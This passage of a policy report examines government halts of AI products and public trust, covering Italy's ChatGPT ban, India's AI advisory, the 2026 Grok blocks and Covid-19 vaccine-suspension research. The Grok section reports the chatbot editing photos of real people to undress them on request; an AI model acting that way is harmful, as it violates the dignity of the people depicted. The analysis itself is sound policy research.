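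Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). But the Garante is an independent authority, and Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, disliked its decision. He said that young people and companies were using ChatGPT for work and that he hoped they would get it back soon. His public disagreement made it harder to suspect that ministers had ordered the block for political reasons.

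### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

On 11 April the board published nine conditions, with deadlines, in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The ban would be suspended as soon as OpenAI met the first seven, which were due by 30 April:

1. Publish a notice explaining how it uses people's data for training.
2. Let people in Italy object to that use, including those who have never used ChatGPT.
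3. Let them correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction is impossible.
4. Show users the notice before they register or return.
5. Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead.
6. Let users object to training on their own conversations.
7. Ask all Italian users their age and turn away minors.

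The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May and run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May.

This list was specific enough for an engineer or a lawyer to know what to build or rewrite, and OpenAI finished the work 17 days later. In the American case, officials never published criteria for restoring Fable 5. However, several of the Italian conditions required little of OpenAI. The age gate relied on whatever age the user typed in. The fifth condition changed the legal justification for training without settling whether the training was lawful. OpenAI met the Garante's conditions for reopening, but that did not show that the original problems were solved.

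The block was also poorly suited to one of those problems. It protected Italians from ChatGPT's errors and kept children off the service, but it did nothing for Italians whose data OpenAI had already used in training, because the same model kept answering questions about them in other countries. The conditions did more than the ban to address that complaint.

### The fine and its annulment

The investigation continued after ChatGPT's return, as the board had said it would. In *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found, among other things, that the company had failed to report the March 2023 breach, had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, and had not run the campaign required by the ninth condition. The deadline for that campaign fell after the service was back online, when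 the Garante could no longer use the ban as leverage.

Rome's ordinary court annulled the Garante's whole decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in one EU country normally answers to that country's authority for data processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no EU base when the alleged breaches happened. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The judge, Damiana Colla, held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland. The Garante argued that it could keep jurisdiction over breaches that had already ended, but she found no legal basis for treating finished and continuing breaches differently.

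Colla did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. She accepted the company's first argument, so she did not need to rule on the other nine. The judgment also did not affect the 2023 emergency order, because OpenAI challenged only the later decision and had no EU base at the time of the ban.

The court found an error about who had the power to act, which counts against the Garante's legal competence but not against its reading of the facts. People can easily mistake such a ruling for a finding that the company did nothing wrong. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling and before the court had published its reasons, described it as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. If specialists could get this wrong, the public surely could too. Anyone who took the annulment as proof that the Garante had been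 careless would lose more trust in it than the evidence justifies.

The ruling may also weaken future regulators. According to *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, it is doubtful whether Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any base there, so possibly nobody can. It gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that a dozen European authorities are investigating. If DeepSeek opened a recognised EU office a month before the first fine, every pending case against it could collapse. This gives regulators some reason to prefer a quick block to a slow investigation, because the block takes effect before the company can move. That incentive is bad for everybody, since a company gets its fullest hearing in a slow investigation.

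### What the Italian ban did to programmers

Because the ban came without warning and applied only in Italy, economists could use it as a natural experiment, comparing Italians with similar people elsewhere. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France before and after the ban.

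They reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download, and only users who had listed an employer or other organisation. The chance that such a user published a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of about 2.4%. Broader measures of these users' activity showed no clear change, nor did any measure for users who had listed no organisation.

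A larger version of the study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced this one and reached quite different conclusions. It followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the analysis, and compared the four working days from 3 April with the four from 27 March. Overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced programmers, defined as those whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, did more. Their chance of any productive activity on a given day rose by about 10% in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's coding errors had been slowing these users down. Experienced programmers closed somewhat fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), but this result was only weakly significant.

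*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. The three estimates range from no overall change to a moderate fall to a large one, depending on whom the researchers counted and what they counted as output. Their only common finding is that any disruption was short, or at least none of them measured a long one. They are also a poor guide to how a similar block would affect productivity now, because the ChatGPT of 2023 was far worse at programming than current models, and other coding tools such as GitHub Copilot stayed available in Italy throughout the ban.

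The evidence on evasion is more consistent. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other EU countries to estimate what Italians would have done without the ban. Google searches about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on Google's relative scale of search interest on the first working day, and 21 points higher on average over the week. Searches show interest rather than use, so the researchers also looked at Tor, a network that hides where a user is. Connections through Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, were about 9% higher than expected that week, while ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

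In the first version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that output had dropped because programmers were busy getting around the ban. The later finding of no overall drop largely removes the need for that explanation, although programmers still seem to have evaded the ban.

### What it did to share prices

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 from Britain and other EU countries of similar industry, size and profitability. During Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT, shares in Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could do or speed up, such as those in information and professional services, lost about 9% relative to the comparison group. With other measures of exposure to AI, the loss was between 7% and 9%. Smaller and younger companies also did worse than larger and older ones. The Italian market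 as a whole did not move significantly.

The 9% loss is too large to have come from four weeks without a chatbot. A company valued at 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it missed an entire month's profit. Either investors feared lasting restrictions on AI in Italy or something else was pulling these shares down. To test the second possibility, Bertomeu and colleagues looked at August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's worsened its outlook for Italy, and found no similar pattern, which makes general nervousness about Italy a less likely cause. But they weighted companies by market value, so bad news at a few large ones could still have strongly influenced the result.

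The shares showed no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT came back. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have damaged investors' confidence in the companies' long-run prospects, perhaps because of uncertainty about privacy rules. This is the closest any of the studies comes to addressing trust. However, the share prices would also fall if investors expected stricter rules but considered the regulator honest and competent.

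The ban also seems to have slowed financial analysts. Those based in Italy became about 11% less likely to issue a forecast than foreign analysts covering the same company. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the version published two years later, focuses on this effect. It also found that forecasts became less accurate and that Italian analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text during the ban, so the ban reduced use of the technology in at least one profession despite the VPNs.

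All of these studies measure disruption and evasion, not trust. Nobody asked the programmers, analysts or investors what they thought of the Garante or of OpenAI. An Italian who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT may have thought the Garante foolish, or may have agreed with it about children's safety but needed ChatGPT to meet a deadline. Evasion does show that a block had limited force. Easily evaded orders may also make a regulator look weak, but the studies did not test this.

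### India's advisory

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory on 1 March 2024 telling platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users, and to label such models as fallible. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) links the advisory to an answer Google's chatbot Gemini gave a journalist who asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. It also places the advisory in a period of growing government scrutiny of foreign technology companies before the national elections.

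The ministry had not defined "under-tested" or "unreliable". Every language model makes mistakes, so a cautious lawyer could have concluded that all of them needed permission. It was also unclear how binding the demand was. An advisory is not a law, but the ministry tied this one to the conditions platforms must meet to avoid liability for what their users post. A company with a lot to lose would probably have treated it as an order. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the deputy IT minister, said a few days later that start-ups did not need permission, which reassured small companies but also showed that the ministry had not made its intentions clear at first.

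Founders of AI companies objected loudly to the advisory. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the American AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India" (IPRMENTLAW, 2024). On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that no longer required permission but still called for labelling.

Whether this reversal restored confidence depends partly on what people had doubted. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the withdrawal as proof of the government's agility. That view has some merit, because many governments would have defended a bad rule for years, and companies deciding whether to launch in India learned that officials would listen. But the same two weeks also showed that the ministry had issued a sweeping demand without working out whom it covered. Developers need regulators to take care to avoid such mistakes as well as to correct them quickly.

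The ministry also did little to explain the change. The law firm JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) attributes it to ambiguities in the first text, while AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) says it was "presumably" due to industry concerns. When lawyers who advise companies on the rules have to guess why a rule disappeared, their clients can't tell what would bring it back. Anyone who suspected that the ministry had really acted because of an unflattering answer about the prime minister also had no reason to drop that suspicion. The reversal probably reduced the immediate worry about launching products more than it improved anyone's opinion of the ministry. This is a judgement based on the sequence of events, since there is no before-and-after measurement of trust.

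### The Grok blocks

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them or put them in sexual poses. They asked for these images in public posts, and Grok's account replied with the results. Anybody on X could see them, including victims and journalists, so regulators didn't need a confidential report to know what the product was doing.

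On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights and dignity, and her ministry summoned X to explain itself. Malaysia blocked Grok a day later. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission said it had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards, but the companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting harmful images after the fact. The commission said it would keep the block until effective safeguards were in place.

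Malaysia therefore gave the companies eight days and two chances to answer while the harm was already happening. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes, over a harm that nobody had yet seen. A government can evidently give warning even when the damage is visible, though in Malaysia's case people went on making the images during the notice period.

X had restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers on 9 January. A few days after the blocks, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X told the regulator about its new safeguards. Indonesia did so on 1 February, after X sent a letter listing its changes, and said it would block Grok again if the violations returned. The changes can't be attributed to the blocks alone, because Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal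 investigation on 12 January and other governments were also pressing X.

As in Italy, users could get past the blocks with a VPN. The blocks also could not protect Indonesians or Malaysians from users in other countries who had their photographs. They probably helped mainly by putting pressure on the company, so the safeguards matter more than the number of days Grok was offline. Unlike in disputes about hacking ability, anyone could test X's promise by asking Grok for a forbidden image and seeing whether it refused.

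### How the cases compare

| Test | Italy, 2023 | India, 2024 | Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | None | Two notices over eight days in Malaysia |
| Threshold set beforehand | Partly: published duties, but no stated trigger for a ban | No: key terms undefined | Partly: such images were already illegal, but no stated trigger for a block |
| Specific reasons | Yes, except for the urgency | Vague | Yes |
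| Access to the evidence | Mostly visible to any user | One chatbot answer, for a rule covering many products | Visible to anyone on X |
| Chance to reply | Meeting after six days, and a right of appeal | Informal, through public protest | Before the block in Malaysia, afterwards in Indonesia |
| Review date | Board had to ratify within 30 days | None | None, but a stated condition for return in Malaysia |

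The Grok blocks were the easiest for an outsider to judge because the reason for them was public. But that clarity came from acting after people had been hurt. A regulator worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons can't wait for that, and publishing its evidence might show others how to do the damage, whereas disclosing that the Grok images existed taught nobody a new technique. The Grok case is therefore good evidence that governments can act quickly and explain their reasons openly, but it doesn't show how to do both when the evidence itself is dangerous.

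Italy's list of conditions would be easier for a security agency to adapt, because the Garante told OpenAI exactly what to change without disclosing anything sensitive. An agency could require, for instance, that a named technique fail in 99% of attempts by an agreed tester, and describe the technique only to the developer. Malaysia's requirement of "effective safeguards" left more to the regulator's discretion, and India's ministry never said what a model would have to do to get permission.

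Each government could cite an existing legal power, but some of these powers constrained officials much more than others. Italy's Garante had to name the articles it relied on, seek ratification and defend itself in court, where it eventually lost on the fine. Indonesia and Malaysia used broad powers over prohibited online content, which let them act within days. Officials could also use those powers against a chatbot that merely embarrassed a minister, as Gemini had embarrassed the Indian government. In January 2026 the public could rule out embarrassment as the motive mostly because it had seen the images. If the evidence had been secret, people would have had to trust the law to restrain the regulator, and the Italian procedure would have given them much better reason to trust it.

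## Vaccine suspensions and experiments on explaining official decisions

In the spring of 2021, regulators suddenly suspended two Covid-19 vaccines while survey teams were already asking people about Covid-19 vaccines. Researchers could therefore measure the effect on trust, which the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban had not done. Governments stopped products that people were already using, within days and on uncertain evidence, much as the US government did in June 2026. Other countries kept using the same vaccine, so researchers could compare them with the countries that had suspended it.

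The larger case concerned AstraZeneca's vaccine. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) recounts that by 10 March 2021 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, had reports of 30 cases of blood clots among about 5 million recipients. Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended the vaccine the next day. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* lists 17 EU countries that had suspended it by 16 March. On 18 March the EMA said that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of these countries soon resumed using it. On 13 April, two US federal health agencies recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six reports of a rare clot in the brain, according to *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*. That pause ended the same month.

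It never became clear whether the AstraZeneca suspensions were justified. The EMA said that clots were no more common among vaccinated people than in the general population, but 12 of the 28 countries in Jain and Lorgelly's study stopped giving the vaccine to some younger people from April onward. The public therefore couldn't easily judge whether its regulator had been right, and it would probably have the same difficulty after many AI halts.

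### How far confidence fell, and for how long

Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt (2021), in *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance*, had the best-timed data. They surveyed people in eight Western countries daily from 10 to 16 March, so they could compare the day before the Nordic suspensions with the days after. They counted people as accepting if they agreed that they would follow the health authorities' advice to get an approved vaccine, which comes close to measuring trust in the authorities as well as in vaccines.

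Vaccine acceptance fell by 8 percentage points across the eight countries. It fell by 11 points in the five that suspended the vaccine (Denmark, Sweden, Germany, France and Italy) and barely changed in Hungary, Britain and the United States. In Germany, France, Italy and Sweden, it fell by a further 7 points once the country's own suspension began, so part of the decline seems to have come from other governments' decisions. The weak point is the baseline, a single day with roughly 70 respondents per country, which makes the 11-point estimate less reliable than one might expect from a study with 20,519 responses.

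*Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) found a smaller effect in a larger survey, using weekly data on more than 35,000 people in the EU. The share who said they were unlikely to get vaccinated rose by 4 points in the week after the suspensions, and most of that rise soon disappeared. People with high trust in science hardly reacted. Among the other two thirds of each country, who had less trust in science, hesitancy rose by over 8 points more. However, people reported their trust in science and their vaccination plans in the same interview. If the suspensions also lowered some people's trust in science, those people would have moved into the low-trust group and made its reaction look stronger.

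Other researchers found no fall in willingness. *Popular support for the COVID-19 vaccination programme appears unaffected* (Jespersgård, 2021) describes a survey that asked 1,491 Danes the same question in February and again in the second half of March. Both times, 89% were willing to be vaccinated. In Britain, which never suspended the vaccine, Comerford, Olivarius and colleagues questioned 241 adults just before the story dominated the news and 305 others just after, and found that neither intentions nor attitudes had worsened (*Did Negative News Regarding the Oxford AstraZeneca Vaccine end in Vaccine Hesitancy?*).

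Timing and wording can explain much of the disagreement. Petersen and his co-authors note that acceptance had been rising in nearly every country until 10 March, so a comparison with February hides a sudden drop. They also cite daily Danish data from a yes-or-no question, which showed no fall. Someone who moved from "somewhat agree" to "neither agree nor disagree" would count as a loss in their own survey but might still answer "yes" to the yes-or-no question. The suspensions probably made many people less sure about vaccination without leading them to refuse it.

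Any loss of confidence also had little visible effect on vaccination. Jain and Lorgelly compared 19 countries that paused the vaccine with 9 that did not, using vaccination records up to early May. After the pause, the share of adults with a first dose of any Covid-19 vaccine was 0.52 percentage points lower in the pausing countries than the comparison predicted, and the share with both doses was 1.49 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. People in the other nine countries also heard the news, so the comparison would not detect a loss of confidence that happened everywhere. The steady vaccine acceptance in Petersen's three non-suspending countries makes such a loss less likely, although Hungary is the only one of them in Jain and Lorgelly's sample.

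Jain and Lorgelly conclude that regulators should hesitate to skip a normal safety pause just to protect public confidence. Their results support this at least for pauses of about a week that end in a public ruling. In none of the countries they studied did a regulator keep a vaccine in use and turn out to be wrong, so they could not measure how much trust that would lose.

The EMA's ruling may have repaired much of the damage. Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022), in *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, compared people in and around Luxembourg surveyed shortly before the agency's press conference with people surveyed shortly after. They estimate that willingness to be vaccinated rose by almost 50 points, from about 33% to 82%. An increase is plausible, but one this large is hard to believe because nobody else measured a loss anywhere near that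 size. The main estimate relies on about 130 people close to the cut-off, and its margin of error runs from 21 to 83 points. Most governments also brought the vaccine back within hours, so the study can't separate the effect of an expert body's reassurance from that of seeing the vaccine in use again.

The American pause had a similarly uneven effect. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* draws on two large internet surveys. The share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant rose before and during the pause and levelled off afterwards, so the pause can't explain the whole increase. People's reactions depended on how much they trusted the health authorities. In *Stemming the tide of distrust*, 23% of unvaccinated respondents said that the pause had strongly influenced them, and these people were more distrustful of Covid-19 vaccines in general. The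 pause may have made them distrustful, or they may already have been distrustful and cited the pause as a good reason.

Both the European and the American results fit the earlier prediction that a halt mostly drives existing camps apart while the average hardly moves.

Many people never learn why a regulator acted. In the American surveys, 66% of respondents had heard of the pause, and 44% of those named blood clots as the reason without prompting. That is only about 29% of all respondents, even though the story concerned their own health. A carefully worded explanation of a jailbreak would probably reach even fewer people directly, so most of the public would depend on how journalists and politicians retold it.

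### The vaccine, its maker and the regulator

People lost far more confidence in AstraZeneca's vaccine than in vaccination. YouGov polled about 8,000 people in seven European countries between 12 and 18 March, and DW's *European trust in AstraZeneca COVID vaccine plunges* (2021) reported that majorities in Germany, France, Spain and Italy now considered the vaccine unsafe. Al Jazeera's *European trust in AstraZeneca COVID vaccine plunges, poll shows* reported that the doubts did not seem to spread to the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions* (de Vries, Claassen and colleagues, 2022) describes two surveys in the Netherlands, with 2,628 responses, that also covered the government's vaccination campaign.

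| What people judged | Country | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca's vaccine | Italy | Share calling it safe fell from 54% to 36% |
| AstraZeneca's vaccine | Spain | Share calling it safe fell from 59% to 38% |
| AstraZeneca's vaccine | Britain (no suspension) | 77% called it safe, close to Pfizer's 79% |
| AstraZeneca's vaccine | Denmark | Just over 5 out of 10 for safety after the pause, against more than 8 for Pfizer's |
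| Covid-19 vaccination in general | Netherlands | No significant change in intentions |
| The government's vaccination campaign | Netherlands | Trust fell by 0.2 on a five-point scale |

The falls of 18 points in Italy and 21 points in Spain are much larger than any credible estimate for vaccination in general. A single question about "trust in vaccines" would have missed this difference, and a single question about "trust in AI" after a halt would have the same problem.

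The Danish and British ratings also show how hard it is to separate the effect of the halt from the effect of the danger behind it. People in both countries heard about the clots, but only the Danish government stopped the vaccine. The difference in ratings suggests that a national decision matters, but it may also reflect Britain's greater familiarity with the vaccine. Britain had by then used it far more than its neighbours, and many people there knew somebody who had received it.

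Trust in the authorities could in theory rise while trust in the product falls. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish survey, thought that Danes saw the extended pause as due diligence and that it would, if anything, increase confidence in the healthcare system. This was his interpretation of the unchanged 89%, and the survey did not measure it. The Dutch researchers did measure trust in the campaign, which fell slightly. Their second survey came after vaccinations had resumed, so people may have been reacting to the reversal as well as to the pause.

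Americans whom the Johnson & Johnson pause had put off became reluctant about all Covid-19 vaccines. Italians seem to have reacted differently. Carrieri and colleagues cite a study by Deiana and others in which the suspension moved people towards Pfizer's vaccine. People who trust the system can treat a halt as news about one product and choose another, while those who already distrust it may take the halt as confirmation of their suspicions about every vaccine.

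None of these results measures trust in AstraZeneca as a company. That gap matters more for AI because the developer keeps running the product after selling it, updates its safeguards and sees what users type. A patient who switched to Pfizer's vaccine no longer dealt with AstraZeneca, while a customer who moved from Fable 5 to another Claude model still depended on Anthropic. Trust in one Anthropic model could therefore fall without much change in trust in the company, but a halt that revealed a dishonest safety claim should reduce both.

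### What happens when officials admit drawbacks and doubts

Experiments can show what officials should have said about a suspension by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same announcement. Surveys taken around a real suspension can't show this, because the public in every country heard many messages at once.

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*, tested vaccine messages on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read specific favourable or unfavourable information about a vaccine, while others read vague reassurance, such as that its side effects were "acceptable". Openness about drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness, and it lowered trust and made people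 more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Petersen's explanation, quoted in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, is that people who get an evasive message feel they may be being misled.

An official who wants people to keep using a product therefore faces a trade-off between the product's reputation and the agency's. This trade-off disappears when an agency is halting a product, because it doesn't need to keep demand high. If the vaccine result carries over, such an agency has even more to gain from being specific.

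Officials may still worry that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw only that number. Another also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

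Across the four experiments, the numerical range reduced trust in the source by 0.03 standard deviations, which is almost nothing, and the verbal statement reduced it by 0.21, a small but real effect. Trust in the number itself fell by 0.15 with the range and by 0.55 with the verbal statement. This loss of trust in the number is partly reasonable, because people should rely less on a figure they know is uncertain.

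The same team ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a live article on unemployment. Some versions gave the rate as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and the statisticians just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment on Covid-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the figure but did not affect trust in its source.

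Officials seem to lose less trust when an estimate proves wrong if they were open about its uncertainty from the start. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate and that there might be things officials did not yet know. At first, both groups trusted the representative equally. Everyone then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident version, ending about a third of a standard deviation below the other group's.

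The experiment doesn't settle whether people value fairness for its own sake or only as a sign of accuracy. The cautious representative kept more trust despite also being wrong, since 40% lies outside the range of 50% to 70%. This may have been a reward for honesty, but the cautious representative also missed by 10 points instead of 20, so people may simply have punished the size of the error.

In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns tested a similar idea with 2,165 people in Britain, but kept the bad news just inside the stated range. Giving a range at the start did not make people less willing to take a hypothetical vaccine. After the bad news, those who had seen a range for its effectiveness were more willing to take it than those who had seen a single number. The benefit of giving a range for safety was weaker and not quite statistically significant.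 Stedtnitz and colleagues suspect that a rise in serious side effects from 2 to 6 in 10,000 looked too small to bother people. Explaining why side effects might emerge later made the vaccine seem slightly less safe, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale.

The safety result is more relevant to AI, and it is a reason for modest expectations. A regulator would probably lose little by giving a range, such as a 5% to 20% chance that a jailbreak would enable a serious attack. It is less clear how much the range would help if the risk turned out to be negligible, because these experiments tested news that was worse than expected. After a needless halt, the product turns out to be safer than expected, and the bad news is only about the regulator.

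Emphasizing uncertainty can also do harm when the evidence is strong. In 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revise its web page on vaccines and autism, which had clearly stated the scientific consensus that there is no link. CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes an experiment that divided 2,989 American adults into three groups, one of which read the old page and another the new one. The study itself, *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), found that the emphasis on uncertainty raised doubt and lowered people's intention to vaccinate. A University of Copenhagen summary (2026) adds that readers of the new page also trusted the health authority behind it less.

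This is consistent with the other experiments. The range from 3.7% to 4.1% showed how uncertain statisticians were, while the revised page suggested that researchers had doubts when they had almost none. An AI agency could make the same mistake by saying that a jailbreak which unlocks one minor behaviour leaves the safety of the whole model uncertain. A developer could make the opposite mistake by presenting a safeguard as certain to work.

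All of these experiments varied what officials told the public, but none varied whether the company had a hearing or whether somebody independent had checked the decision. The results support giving reasons and admitting doubt, but they don't show whether the public thinks better of a regulator for listening to a developer before acting.

### Experiments on how to regulate AI

Researchers have also begun to run experiments on AI regulation, mostly about who should make the rules and for what purpose. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Each proposal put either safety or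 innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology firms, and worked nationally or internationally.

Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large and varied by country. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments to firms, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Americans were indifferent between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

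The strong preference for safety suggests that many people would be open to a halt they believed was about safety, but it does not show that they would accept a particular one. Respondents judged general proposals for AI in workplaces, policing and war, not the loss of a tool they were using. The survey also took place six months before the Fable 5 order.

Trust in government was not clearly related to support for regulation in this survey. But in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted the government more were also more supportive of regulating AI, while people who trusted AI more tended to be less supportive. The questions may explain the difference, because Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation, and someone can agree with that while doubting that the current government would regulate it well. Support for regulation is therefore a poor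 measure of trust in the regulator.

Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary the evidence behind a decision or the procedure for reaching it, which are the features most in dispute after an abrupt halt. A fairly inexpensive experiment could vary both. Participants would read a news report about a halted model. The report would vary whether the agency gave specific reasons or cited national security, whether an independent reviewer confirmed the danger or was absent, and whether the developer had a hearing. Half the participants would later learn that the danger was real, and half that it was not. Researchers would then ask separate questions about the model, its developer and the agency to find out whose reputation each feature protects, and whether a fair hearing still helps an agency that was wrong.

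### From vaccines to AI models

The vaccine results probably understate how much an abrupt AI halt would damage public trust. Pausing a medicine to investigate side effects is an established procedure, and officials in 2021 could present it as one. The EMA was a recognised arbiter and ruled a week after the first national suspensions. In June 2026 no comparable body was responsible for deciding between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, and the controls applied "until further notice". Jain and Lorgelly think a short pause and a prompt public ruling probably limited the damage in Europe, and the Fable 5 order came with neither.

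The vaccine studies also measure only the public's reaction, not the industry's. Even if public confidence recovered within a month, a manufacturer or an AI developer could have learned to report fewer flaws, and surveys of the public would not detect that change.

The cases also differ in who bears the risk. People who accept a vaccine take both the risk and much of the benefit, so a pause protects the same people it inconveniences. Most users of Fable 5 faced no personal danger from a jailbreak, and they lost a tool so that strangers would be safer. They therefore have less reason than Danish patients to see a halt as care for their own safety, while people who never use the model get the protection without losing anything. Trust could easily move in opposite directions in these two groups, and an average of the whole public might hide this.

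Willingness to be vaccinated also has no good equivalent in AI. Health authorities needed most of the population to accept a vaccine, so a fall of even a few percentage points was a problem. No regulator needs most people to use a particular chatbot, and if people avoid a model because it is unsafe, the halt has worked as intended. For AI, it matters more whether people believe the agency's next statement, which the vaccine studies measured less often than willingness.

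Secret evidence limits the comparison more seriously. The EMA could publish the number of clots without helping anyone cause one. An AI agency can similarly publish how often a technique worked, against how many targets and how much better than on rival models, without describing the technique. But a security agency that releases one statistic from a classified file invites the suspicion that it chose the number to suit a decision already made. Participants in the experiments with unemployment figures had little reason to suspect this. The nearest equivalent to the EMA's role would be a body that can see the whole file and had no part in the original order.

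Vagueness may also have different effects when a regulator halts a model. The vague message in the experiment by Petersen and colleagues was reassuring, whereas an unexplained halt is alarming and could make people overestimate the model's danger as well as suspect the agency. The loss of trust in the authority is the part of the result most likely to carry over, because the explanation that people feel misled when officials avoid specifics would apply to both messages.

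The effect of politics is harder to judge. Van der Bles and colleagues repeated their test with migration statistics, a divisive subject in Britain. People with negative views of immigration had less trust in the figures and the civil servants to begin with, but stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, left-right ideology did not shape preferences about how to regulate AI. These results suggest that people who disagree politically can still respond similarly to candour.

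However, the migration figures came from unnamed civil servants, and the AI proposals named no party or company. The Fable 5 order came from an administration already quarrelling with the company, so people could read the same statement as an honest warning or a pretext, depending on what they thought of President Trump. Including a numerical range does not settle doubts about the administration's motive.

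## Surveys of public trust in governments and AI developers

Months before the order of June 2026, most Americans doubted that their government could regulate AI well, and most doubted the AI companies too. Pollsters use different questions to measure concern about the technology, support for regulating it, trust in the government to do so, and trust in the companies, but headlines often combine these four attitudes as "trust in AI". A halt could change any one of them without changing the others.

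### Concern about AI and support for regulating it

Public concern about AI rose sharply in 2023 and has hardly changed since. Pew, a non-partisan American research organisation, regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The "more concerned" share was 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). For the latest figure, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, while Fable 5 was offline. The share was 50% a year earlier, and the two-point difference could be sampling error.

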